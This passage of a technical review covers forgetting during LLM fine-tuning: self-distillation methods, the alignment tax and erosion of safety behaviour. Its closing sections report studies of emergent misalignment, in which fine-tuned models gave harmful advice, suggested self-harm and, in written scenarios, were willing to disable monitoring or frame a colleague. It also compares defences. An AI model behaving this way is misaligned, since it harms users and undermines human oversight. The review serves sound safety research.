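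| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 points |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzle | SFT on its own earlier answers | 796.7 | 25.3 points |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzle | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 points |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on each task, as the law predicts. But on general knowledge, the kind of SFT with the larger divergence forgot less than the other, and a divergence of 70.6 on the puzzle came with less forgetting than one of 3.0 on general knowledge. Each estimate used only 100 examples, and differences in answer length could affect the comparison between tasks. Even so, a developer could not pick one safe divergence and use it for every task.

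Model size also affects forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that helpfulness and safety scores fell as models moved further from their starting point in KL divergence, but that larger models were less susceptible. A single curve relating KL divergence to these scores would therefore not fit models of every size.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) describes a more surprising exception. RL retained more of the model's older abilities than SFT did, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the starting model's. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on science questions with each method. They then looked for the circuit, or set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens), that determined its answers to chemistry questions.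 The RL model kept about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and the SFT model kept about 52%.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on the older tasks instead of the new one, so their result does not refute the law. It shows that one model can change its outputs on old tasks more than another and still perform better on them, because harmless changes and improvements also increase KL. Their RL model also started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

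The circuit figures are weak evidence for the cause of retention. The original circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total, and the SFT circuit contained about 265. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46% of the original heads, so the 52% overlap after SFT is barely above chance. For RL, chance would give about 51%. Another weakness is that the search identified heads used for the new task, not for the older abilities that the model might have lost. Repeating the search with a different random seed and on the older tasks would make the comparison much more informative.

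### How much on-policy data does training need?

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, question whether on-policy data matter at all. They distilled larger teachers into students with at most 1.5 billion parameters, changing only whether the student or the teacher generated the training text, the direction of the KL divergence, or the learning rate. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven general tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had generated the text. With KL(teacher‖student), new-task accuracy was about the same at both rates.

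These results may be compatible with the RL experiments. In distillation, the student learns to match the same teacher whoever writes the text, so training on its own text doesn't greatly change what it learns. RL has no teacher, and the model's own samples determine which correct answers it learns. The main benefit of on-policy data may therefore be that it leads to a solution near the starting model. In the digit experiment, SFT on an RL model's labels worked as well as RL, which supports this interpretation.

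The distillation results also show that the effects of a high learning rate can easily be mistaken for a fault of SFT. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) similarly reports that mild SFT learned efficiently, while aggressive SFT can harm both unrelated abilities and the new task. However, when Chen and colleagues trained on the starting model's own answers at a tenth of their usual learning rate, the model forgot less but failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

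Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass and trained it on the correct ones. This method matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Using the starting model's correct answers throughout did much worse, even though they are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to that model. One likely reason is that the model overfits to the wording of a fixed sample, whereas fresh answers reflect the whole range of what it currently produces.

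Generating answers once per pass is simpler and takes less compute than generating them at every step, but the model must still get some answers right by itself. If its chance of solving a problem is one in a million, eight attempts will almost always earn no reward, and the model will learn nothing from them. A developer who wants to teach that skill needs demonstrations or an easier way for the model to learn it.

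## Can a model learn from demonstrations while staying close to its original outputs?

A model can often learn from demonstrations while staying close to its original outputs if it acts as its own teacher. A copy of the model gets an example answer in its prompt, and the model being trained learns to match the copy's output probabilities without the example in its prompt. In early experiments, this method taught new tasks better than SFT and caused much less forgetting. Later studies found that the method can harm models that reason at length, and that a related method caused more forgetting than RL over a sequence of tasks.

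RL keeps a model fairly close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own answers, but it needs a reward. A program can check the final number in a maths problem but can't easily judge an explanation of a diagnosis. For tasks like the second, developers often have only example answers. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer a reward from those examples, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues point out in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) that it succeeds only under strong assumptions about the reward.

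### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Their alternative, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to an example in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each training step works like this:

1. Give the student, which is the current model, a question $x$ and let it write an answer $y$.
2. Give the teacher the same question, a demonstration $c$ of a good answer, and an instruction to respond in its own way.
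3. Run the student's answer through both models and record their next-token probabilities at every position.
4. Change the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

The teacher writes nothing during training. It only supplies probabilities for text that the student wrote. With $\theta$ for the student's weights and $\phi$ for the teacher's, the loss is

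$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\right)$$

Suppose at some position the student gives the right tool a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.1. The log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for the right tool and $\ln\frac{1}{7} \approx -1.95$ for the wrong one. Shenfeld and colleagues show that minimising this loss is equivalent to RL with these log-ratios as the reward, so the demonstration takes the place of a reward function.

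The derivation uses KL(student‖teacher), but the researchers report that KL(teacher‖student) worked best. Their pseudocode still gives the gradient for KL(student‖teacher), so it is unclear which one the main experiments used. KL(teacher‖student) has an advantage when the student almost never produces the right token. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.899 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. KL(teacher‖student) then pushes up the first token's score about 90 times as hard, because KL(student‖teacher) multiplies each token's gradient by the student's probability for that token, here 0.001.

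The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$$

Shenfeld and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05. Training was stable with a teacher frozen at the starting weights, but the results were worse because the teacher didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, since random fluctuations fed back into the targets. The average is a compromise between the two, but it gradually reduces the starting model's influence on the teacher. With $\alpha=0.02$, the starting weights make up 36% of the teacher after 50 steps and 2% after 200.

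SDFT therefore depends on the demonstration making the teacher's answers correct without changing them much more than necessary. The researchers tested this on a tool-use task with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. The model chose the right tool call for 42% of requests without a demonstration and for 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. Copying the demonstration would also score 100%, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the starting model, with a KL(teacher‖start) of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained with SFT.

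### What SDFT learns and retains

The table shows results for the same model on three new tasks. "Older" is the average score on six general tests, including tests of knowledge, coding and instruction following. The third and fourth rows show two other ways to limit the forgetting that SFT causes.

| Method | Science | Older | Tool use | Older | Medicine | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.1% | 65.5% | 42.9% | 65.5% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
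| SFT | 66.2% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 60.2% |
| SFT, then distillation from the starting model | 66.0% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 35.6% | 62.6% |
| Reweighted SFT | 54.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 36.2% | 64.0% |
| SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

SDFT learned the most on every new task and lost at most 1 point on average across other abilities. The loss in instruction following was larger after training on science, where the score fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with SFT. The researchers chose each method's settings by new-task score alone, but SDFT also had the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping other abilities when they plotted many trained models.

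They then trained one model on all three tasks in turn. With SFT, performance on each task dropped once training moved to the next. With SDFT, the model learned each new task and maintained its performance on the earlier ones.

SDFT also taught the model new facts. The researchers collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in pre-training, and generated questions and answers from them. After SDFT, the model got every detail right on 89% of test questions, compared with 80% after SFT and 9% after training on the articles alone. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. The teacher's prompt included both the article and the answer. When it included only the article, the share of questions on which the student got every detail right fell from 89% to 75%.

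The contrast was sharpest for OLMo 3 7B Think, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The medical demonstrations contained no such reasoning, so SFT trained the model to write less reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, answers averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. The teacher had the same short demonstrations but still reasoned in the model's usual way.

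To test whether the student had to write the training text itself, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained it on tool-use answers that the teacher had written. Ordinary SFT and distillation on those answers both beat SFT on the original demonstrations, but neither matched SDFT. Part of the improvement therefore comes from having a good teacher, and the rest from on-policy training.

### What it costs and where it struggles

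SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes roughly four times as long, because the student generates an answer to every question. But it needs only one answer per question, whereas GRPO needs a group.

The method also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the science task, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion.

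Student models sometimes copy phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even though their own prompt contains no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer largely prevents this, though the researchers call this fix a heuristic.

A more basic limit is that SDFT struggles to change a model's style of answering. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. Because the teacher stays close to the starting model, it provides little to learn from when a developer wants very different behaviour.

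### Reweighting the examples or repairing the model afterwards

The reweighted SFT in the table is DFT, a method from Yongliang Wu and colleagues. It treats a fixed dataset as if the model had written it, which in effect multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. If a token has a probability of 0.01, ordinary SFT pushes up its score with a strength of 0.99, and DFT with a strength of 0.0099. If the probability is 0.9, the strengths are 0.10 and 0.09. The model therefore changes little in response to low-probability tokens, which protects its older abilities but can slow learning. DFT retained more than SFT on all three tasks but scored 11.4 points lower on science.

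Another method, from 2024, has the model rewrite the example answers in its own words before SFT. It shares the name self-distillation fine-tuning with the newer method, and *iSDFT* (2026) distinguishes the two. The older method trains on a fixed set of rewritten answers, so it is not on-policy.

Developers can instead let the model forget and then repair it. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, then using the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher. In the repair stage, the fine-tuned model answers general chat prompts unrelated to the documents, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

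| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data in the mixture were Qwen3-8B's own answers, a form of self-generated replay. Training on them prevented most of the damage, and distillation then recovered most of what remained without losing the new knowledge. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of distillation recovered between 45% and 81% of the average loss on older abilities, though this method can only restore abilities that its prompts exercise.

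Lu also tested SFT on a model's own answers and found that it made Qwen3-32B worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Lu suggests that sampling noise is the cause, as in replay with the next-token loss. Once the noise has changed the model, the fixed answers no longer match its current outputs, and the errors build up. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student keeps generating new answers, and training on them keeps moving it back toward the fixed teacher.

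### Learning from error messages

Self-distillation can also use feedback in place of a demonstration. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, with a method they call self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The student attempts a problem several times. The teacher's prompt then includes the error message from a failed attempt or, if there is one, a successful solution from another attempt, so every demonstration comes from the model itself.

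GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, whereas SDPO can single out a mistake. In one example, the student writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then lowers the probability of the few tokens that set the end of the range and leaves most of the code alone.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B after training on programming problems. The last column averages four tests of instruction following, writing and general knowledge.

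| Method | Programming | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4% |

SDPO learned much more than GRPO, but their retention differed by only 0.6 points. Like SDFT, SDPO works better in larger models, and it did worse than GRPO in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also needs a stable teacher. With the current student as the teacher, training eventually diverged, and accuracy never rose above 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 49.3% with a moving-average teacher.

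### When self-distillation forgets more than RL

SDPO did much worse over a sequence of tasks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first task, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on competition maths, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the starting model. By the end of the sequence, its maths score had fallen to 34.4%, and it scored 9.9% on tool use, compared with the starting model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

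With a fast-moving teacher, which moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that SDPO reinforces the teacher's small errors at every token, and that these errors return to the teacher when it is updated towards the student. In training on maths alone, updating the teacher only once every ten steps raised the average score on five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%, with about the same total movement.

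They also prove that a self-teacher is generally further from the starting model than it needs to be. In the earlier example with four answers, the model started at $(0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2)$, only the first two answers were correct, and the closest distribution that is always right was 0.69 nats away. If a demonstration of the second answer turns the teacher into $(0.3, 0.7, 0, 0)$, the teacher is also always right, but its distance is

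$$0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.28 \text{ nats}$$

That is less than the 2.30 nats for SFT on the second answer alone, but more than necessary, because the teacher gives the answer in its prompt a higher probability than other equally correct answers.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves that a model trained by self-distillation can learn new tasks and still produce its old correct reasoning, whereas SFT drives the old reasoning towards zero probability wherever it conflicts with the new task. The SDPO results suggest that real training does not always meet the proof's conditions. SDFT did retain earlier tasks in Shenfeld and colleagues' sequence, but that sequence was shorter and included no maths.

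### The problem with thinking models

Thinking models write long chains of reasoning in which they try approaches, check them and change course. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on 15,000 maths problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt. They used the same prompt wording as SDFT, but with a frozen teacher and a symmetric measure of divergence. The scores below are averages over three maths competitions, with 16 attempts at each problem.

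| Model | Before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The researchers repeated the training with two more random seeds, and all 15 runs ended below the starting model. The drop for OLMo was small enough to be due to chance.

Training capped answers at 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed nearly 39,000, so the models might have just got used to short answers. To check, Kaur and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same limit but with Qwen3 8B as the teacher. The student scored 35.0% when the teacher's prompt included the solutions and 39.2%, slightly above its starting score, when it didn't, so the short limit alone can't explain the damage. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm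 than giving it the full solution. Turning off the student's long reasoning during training left the 4-billion-parameter model's score unchanged.

A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to search for it, so it gives little probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark a change of direction. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher's probability for the word "but" was about 300,000 times lower than the student's. The student learns to write shorter, more direct answers, but at test time it has no solution to rely on. Training shortened the average answer from about 19,400 tokens to 15,400. The trained models did as well as before, or better, when the tests allowed only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and worse when they allowed more. Hübotter and colleagues had also found that SDPO led to shorter answers with fewer words like "wait", but in their experiments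 accuracy was higher than with GRPO, and they counted the change as an improvement in efficiency.

These results are compatible with the gain that Shenfeld and colleagues reported for OLMo 3 7B Think. Their medical demonstrations contained no long reasoning and taught a task on which the model was weak, whereas the Qwen models were already good at maths and had less to learn from the solutions. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured only medical accuracy and answer length for the OLMo model, so they could have missed a decline in its maths. Kaur and colleagues did not test learning over several tasks, which is the main purpose of SDFT.

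Others have since tried to fix the problem. Kaur and colleagues note that Siyan Zhao and colleagues, who developed a closely related method, now leave deliberation words out of the teacher's signal to keep training stable. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, confirm the drop but show that protecting such words is not enough to prevent it. Self-distillation lowered Qwen3 1.7B's score on one competition from 38.1% to 33.9%. When they ignored the teacher at the half of positions where the student was least certain, words such as "wait" became as common as before training, but the score was still 33.9%. The teacher's corrections at those positions evidently mattered too.

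Their own method keeps the corrections but mixes in the starting model's probabilities:

$$p_{\text{target}} = U\,p_{\text{start}} + (1-U)\,p_{\text{teacher}}$$

It applies this only at the 20% of positions where the student is least certain, and only when the teacher gives the student's chosen token a lower probability than the student did. At those positions $U$ is at least a half and grows with the disagreement, and elsewhere it is zero. The score on the same competition rose to 40.6%, above the starting model's, although words such as "wait" remained less common than before training. Across four maths tests, Qwen3 4B averaged 69.2% before training, 67.0% after ordinary self-distillation and 70.2% with the mixed target. A simpler version with $U$ fixed at a half did slightly worse on the two Qwen models and equally well on a third. Peng and colleagues tested only mathematics, so it is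 not yet clear whether tying the student to the starting model this way also protects unrelated abilities.

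## What does forgetting mean for alignment training and safety behaviour?

Alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, can weaken abilities the model gained in pre-training. Later fine-tuning can then weaken the safe behaviour that alignment training added. Keeping a model close to its starting point can help with both problems, but it also preserves the starting model's faults.

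### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Researchers call the loss of ability during alignment training the alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported an early case at OpenAI. They turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Fine-tune GPT-3 on example answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Ask people to rank several answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict their preferences.
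3. Use RL to make the model write answers that the reward model scores highly.

This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. In the RL step, the model maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\ln \pi(z)\right]$$

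where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from step 1, $r$ is the reward and $z$ is a piece of pre-training text. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log-ratio is KL(tuned‖start), with the model from step 1 as the start. An answer that has become 20 times as likely loses $0.02 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.06$ of its reward at the default $\beta$ of 0.02. The main purpose of this penalty is to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. The last term is a form of replay, which OpenAI could use because it had GPT-3's training data.

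The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After step 1 | RL without replay | RL with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and reasoning (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible ending | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

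Replay recovered most of the losses with little effect on people's preferences, though it roughly doubled the training time. It helped much less on DROP with no worked examples in the prompt, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, RL without replay 13.1 and RL with replay 15.2.

A stronger KL penalty could not replace replay. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself, but the reading scores did not recover and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty covered only customers' prompts and the model's answers to them, while replay covered a much wider range of text.

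RL caused more forgetting than SFT on three of these four tests, unlike in most of the direct comparisons described earlier. The reward may explain part of the difference. It reflected what people liked about whole answers, so it could change the model's style on every kind of prompt, and a change in style alone can lower some of these scores. SQuAD, for example, measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer. If the reference is "1912", the reply "It sank in 1912" scores 0.4 out of 1. Part of the measured tax could therefore be a change in default behaviour, with no loss of reading ability.

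Ouyang and colleagues also explain why the tax matters for safety. If an alignment method makes models less capable, developers have a reason not to use it.

### Reducing the tax

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several remedies for forgetting on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first taught it to follow instructions, then repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell, while commonsense scores rose and then fell.

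Early stopping, penalties on weights or outputs, and LoRA all reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all of these methods. It also beat replay on two of three groups of tests, even when replay used four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text covered too little of what the model had learned, since it made up only about 0.01% of the pre-training data.

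They then averaged different layers in different proportions. Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the older abilities, perhaps because those layers hold basic features of language that both need. In Zephyr-7B-β, a model aligned with direct preference optimisation, varying the proportions by layer raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small, but Harmon and colleagues found that averaging often makes language models worse. It may work better here because the two models differ only by a round of RLHF, which may have moved the weights less.

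*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead changes the updates themselves. It uses orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of a safety update that would, to a first approximation, harm general ability. In the two-weight model, the old answer changes when the weights move along $(1,1)$, so removing that part of the new task's gradient leaves steps along $(1,-1)$. These steps lead from $(1,1)$ to $(3,-1)$, where both answers are right. In a large network, the approximation holds only for small steps, so some damage can still build up.

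Developers can also select which human preferences to train on, as in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026). That paper measures the tax from the model just before preference training, whereas *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measures it from the raw pre-trained model. The baseline affects how large the tax appears. On the SQuAD test above, InstructGPT without replay scores about 18 points below GPT-3 but 14 below the model after step 1.

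Moving alignment into pre-training may not avoid the alignment tax either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that doing so improved alignment but lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, though a change in the order of the training data may have contributed to the drop.

Besides accuracy, a model can also lose calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) finds that post-training severely damages calibration, and that merging the pre-trained and instruction-tuned weights is a remedy that takes little compute. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that raw pre-trained models predict people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. This is a loss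 for a psychologist who wants to simulate volunteers, but not for someone who wants an assistant to avoid human mistakes.

### When later fine-tuning weakens safety

Models can forget safe behaviour too. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned language model can compromise its safety even when the user does not intend it. Harmless training data usually contain many helpful answers and few refusals, so nothing in the loss maintains the model's tendency to refuse. In the *CapTrack* experiments, even preference optimisation on legal data slightly weakened refusals.

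The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data varies widely. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on good answers to coding, legal, medical or security questions. On open-ended questions about other subjects, 0.08% of the model's answers were harmful before training and between 0% and 1.34% were harmful afterwards.

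Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found a much larger effect with harmless-looking data. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art and similar matters. Its average misalignment score rose from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines false answers, harmful advice, and willingness in written scenarios to disable monitoring or frame a colleague. Developers therefore cannot judge the risk just by checking the training data for dangerous content.

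### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist views.

Forgetting is one possible explanation for emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning may erode what the model learned in alignment training. Kaczér and colleagues note that harmless data can also cause some emergent misalignment, as this explanation predicts. But their results suggest that forgetting accounts for only a small part of the effect. Fine-tuning on good legal answers raised the share of harmful answers on other subjects to 0.33%, while fine-tuning on subtly harmful legal answers raised it to 25.29%. If training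 on a new subject were enough to erase safe behaviour, the two figures should have been much closer.

In code, the figures were 1.34% and 4.01%, so ordinary forgetting could account for about a third of the effect. The comparison may understate the role of forgetting, because a model usually assigns harmful answers a lower probability at the start and has to change more to learn them. Still, forgetting how to refuse would not by itself lead a model to give harmful advice in reply to an everyday question.

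A second explanation is that the model learns a general trait from narrow examples. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful on only one subject, and gives a more stable solution. Other researchers have found directions in models' internal features that correspond to an "evil" personality. Adding or removing these directions changes the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

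Tagade and colleagues propose instead that training destabilises the model's usual character without giving it a coherent new one. When they asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. The models also became little better than chance at recognising their own summaries. Training models on random labels for that recognition task made emergent misalignment worse. However, GPT-4.1 still identified itself correctly after training on insecure code, unless the prompt asked it to reply as a Python string.

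After training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, Tagade and colleagues trained it further on one of four harmless datasets, each with 2,000 examples. All four lowered the average misalignment score to between 0.05 and 0.08, even the one made up of general-knowledge questions. Those questions teach almost nothing about how to treat people, so most of the aligned behaviour must have survived in the weights. In two open models, recovery depended more on the data, and good financial and medical advice generally worked best.

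Training on the same harmless data beforehand did not reliably protect models. Qwen2.5 32B became more misaligned after training on risky financial advice if it had first been trained on good financial or medical advice. Training models to recognise their own writing gave the most consistent protection, though it was not the best method in every case.

### Comparing defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues tested defences that a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using LoRA, on four datasets of subtly harmful answers. Each training set had 5,400 examples. The main defences were:

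- **KL penalty.** Penalise changes from the original model's token probabilities on the training examples.
- **LDIFS.** Penalise changes in the model's internal features on those examples.
- **Persona vectors.** Add an "evil" direction to the model's internal features during training, so that its weights have less reason to move that way, then remove it.
- **Inoculation prompting.** Tell the model during training that it is malicious, so that it associates the harmful answers with that instruction.
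- **Safe data.** Mix in harmless instructions and answers, equal to 5% of the training set.

They chose the safe data either at random or by a score. For an example $d$, the score is

$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's loss on the answer, $\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the losses are 1.0 and 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the aligned model but not to the misaligned ones. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

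The table shows the share of answers to general questions that a language-model judge rated as both coherent and misaligned, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 4.01% | 25.29% | 19.75% | 26.25% |
| KL penalty | 0.38% | 2.21% | 1.58% | 2.04% |
| LDIFS | 3.64% | 26.75% | 20.21% | 24.42% |
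| Persona vectors | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.17% | 1.75% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92% | 16.46% | 9.75% | 17.88% |
| Random safe data | 0.58% | 2.33% | 4.42% | 1.38% |
| Selected safe data | 0.30% | 0.79% | 1.48% | 1.26% |

The KL penalty, persona vectors and selected data each removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment. LDIFS removed almost none, but the test was probably too weak to rule out feature matching in general. On legal data, all five penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1 gave results between 25.3% and 26.9%. Since a hundredfold increase made so little difference, even the strongest penalty may have been too small to affect training.

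Without a defence, the larger model became more misaligned, at 40.83% on legal data. The KL penalty reduced this to 5.83%, persona vectors to 0.58%, random safe data to 3.21% and selected safe data to 4.01%. Selecting the safe data therefore had no advantage over choosing it at random in that case. With ten times as much added data, misalignment fell to 0.71% for random data and 0.25% for selected data.

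### What the defences cost

A defence is of little use to customers if it prevents the model from learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems that redefined the operators. In one version, plus and multiply swapped meanings, so "4 + 2" was 8. They also used reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the share of exactly right answers, with the range across three sets of redefined operators.

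| Training | Normal operators | Redefined operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40.8% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 37.0% | 30.0–37.7% | 41.60% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0–1% | 44.55% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29.4–37.7% | 39.45% |
| Persona vectors | 36.8% | 31.8–39.2% | 48.80% |
| Selected safe data | 37.1% | 32.5–38.5% | 40.30% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the redefined operators, although on Faroese it did slightly better than with ordinary SFT. One difference is that the starting model's predictions strongly favoured the usual meaning of a plus sign, which was wrong for this task, whereas it may mainly have lacked knowledge of Faroese.

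Even so, complete failure is surprising at a penalty strength of 0.1. Under the single-prompt formula given earlier for KL(start‖tuned), the right token still gets more than 90% of the probability at that strength. The order of the two distributions in the divergence, or the way the code scaled it, may have made the penalty much stronger in practice. A weaker penalty might have let the model learn the new operators.

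Each result in these two tables comes from a single run. Five further runs of ordinary SFT on Faroese averaged 40.68%, with a standard deviation of 0.71 points, so the KL model's score is probably not just due to chance. However, the run with the KL penalty was not repeated.

The results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. These are the results for the smaller model on legal data, from a separate set of runs:

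| KL penalty strength | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.03 | 18.38% | 19.57% |
| 0.1 | 2.96% | 9.20% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.63% |
| 1.0 | 0.17% | 0.07% |

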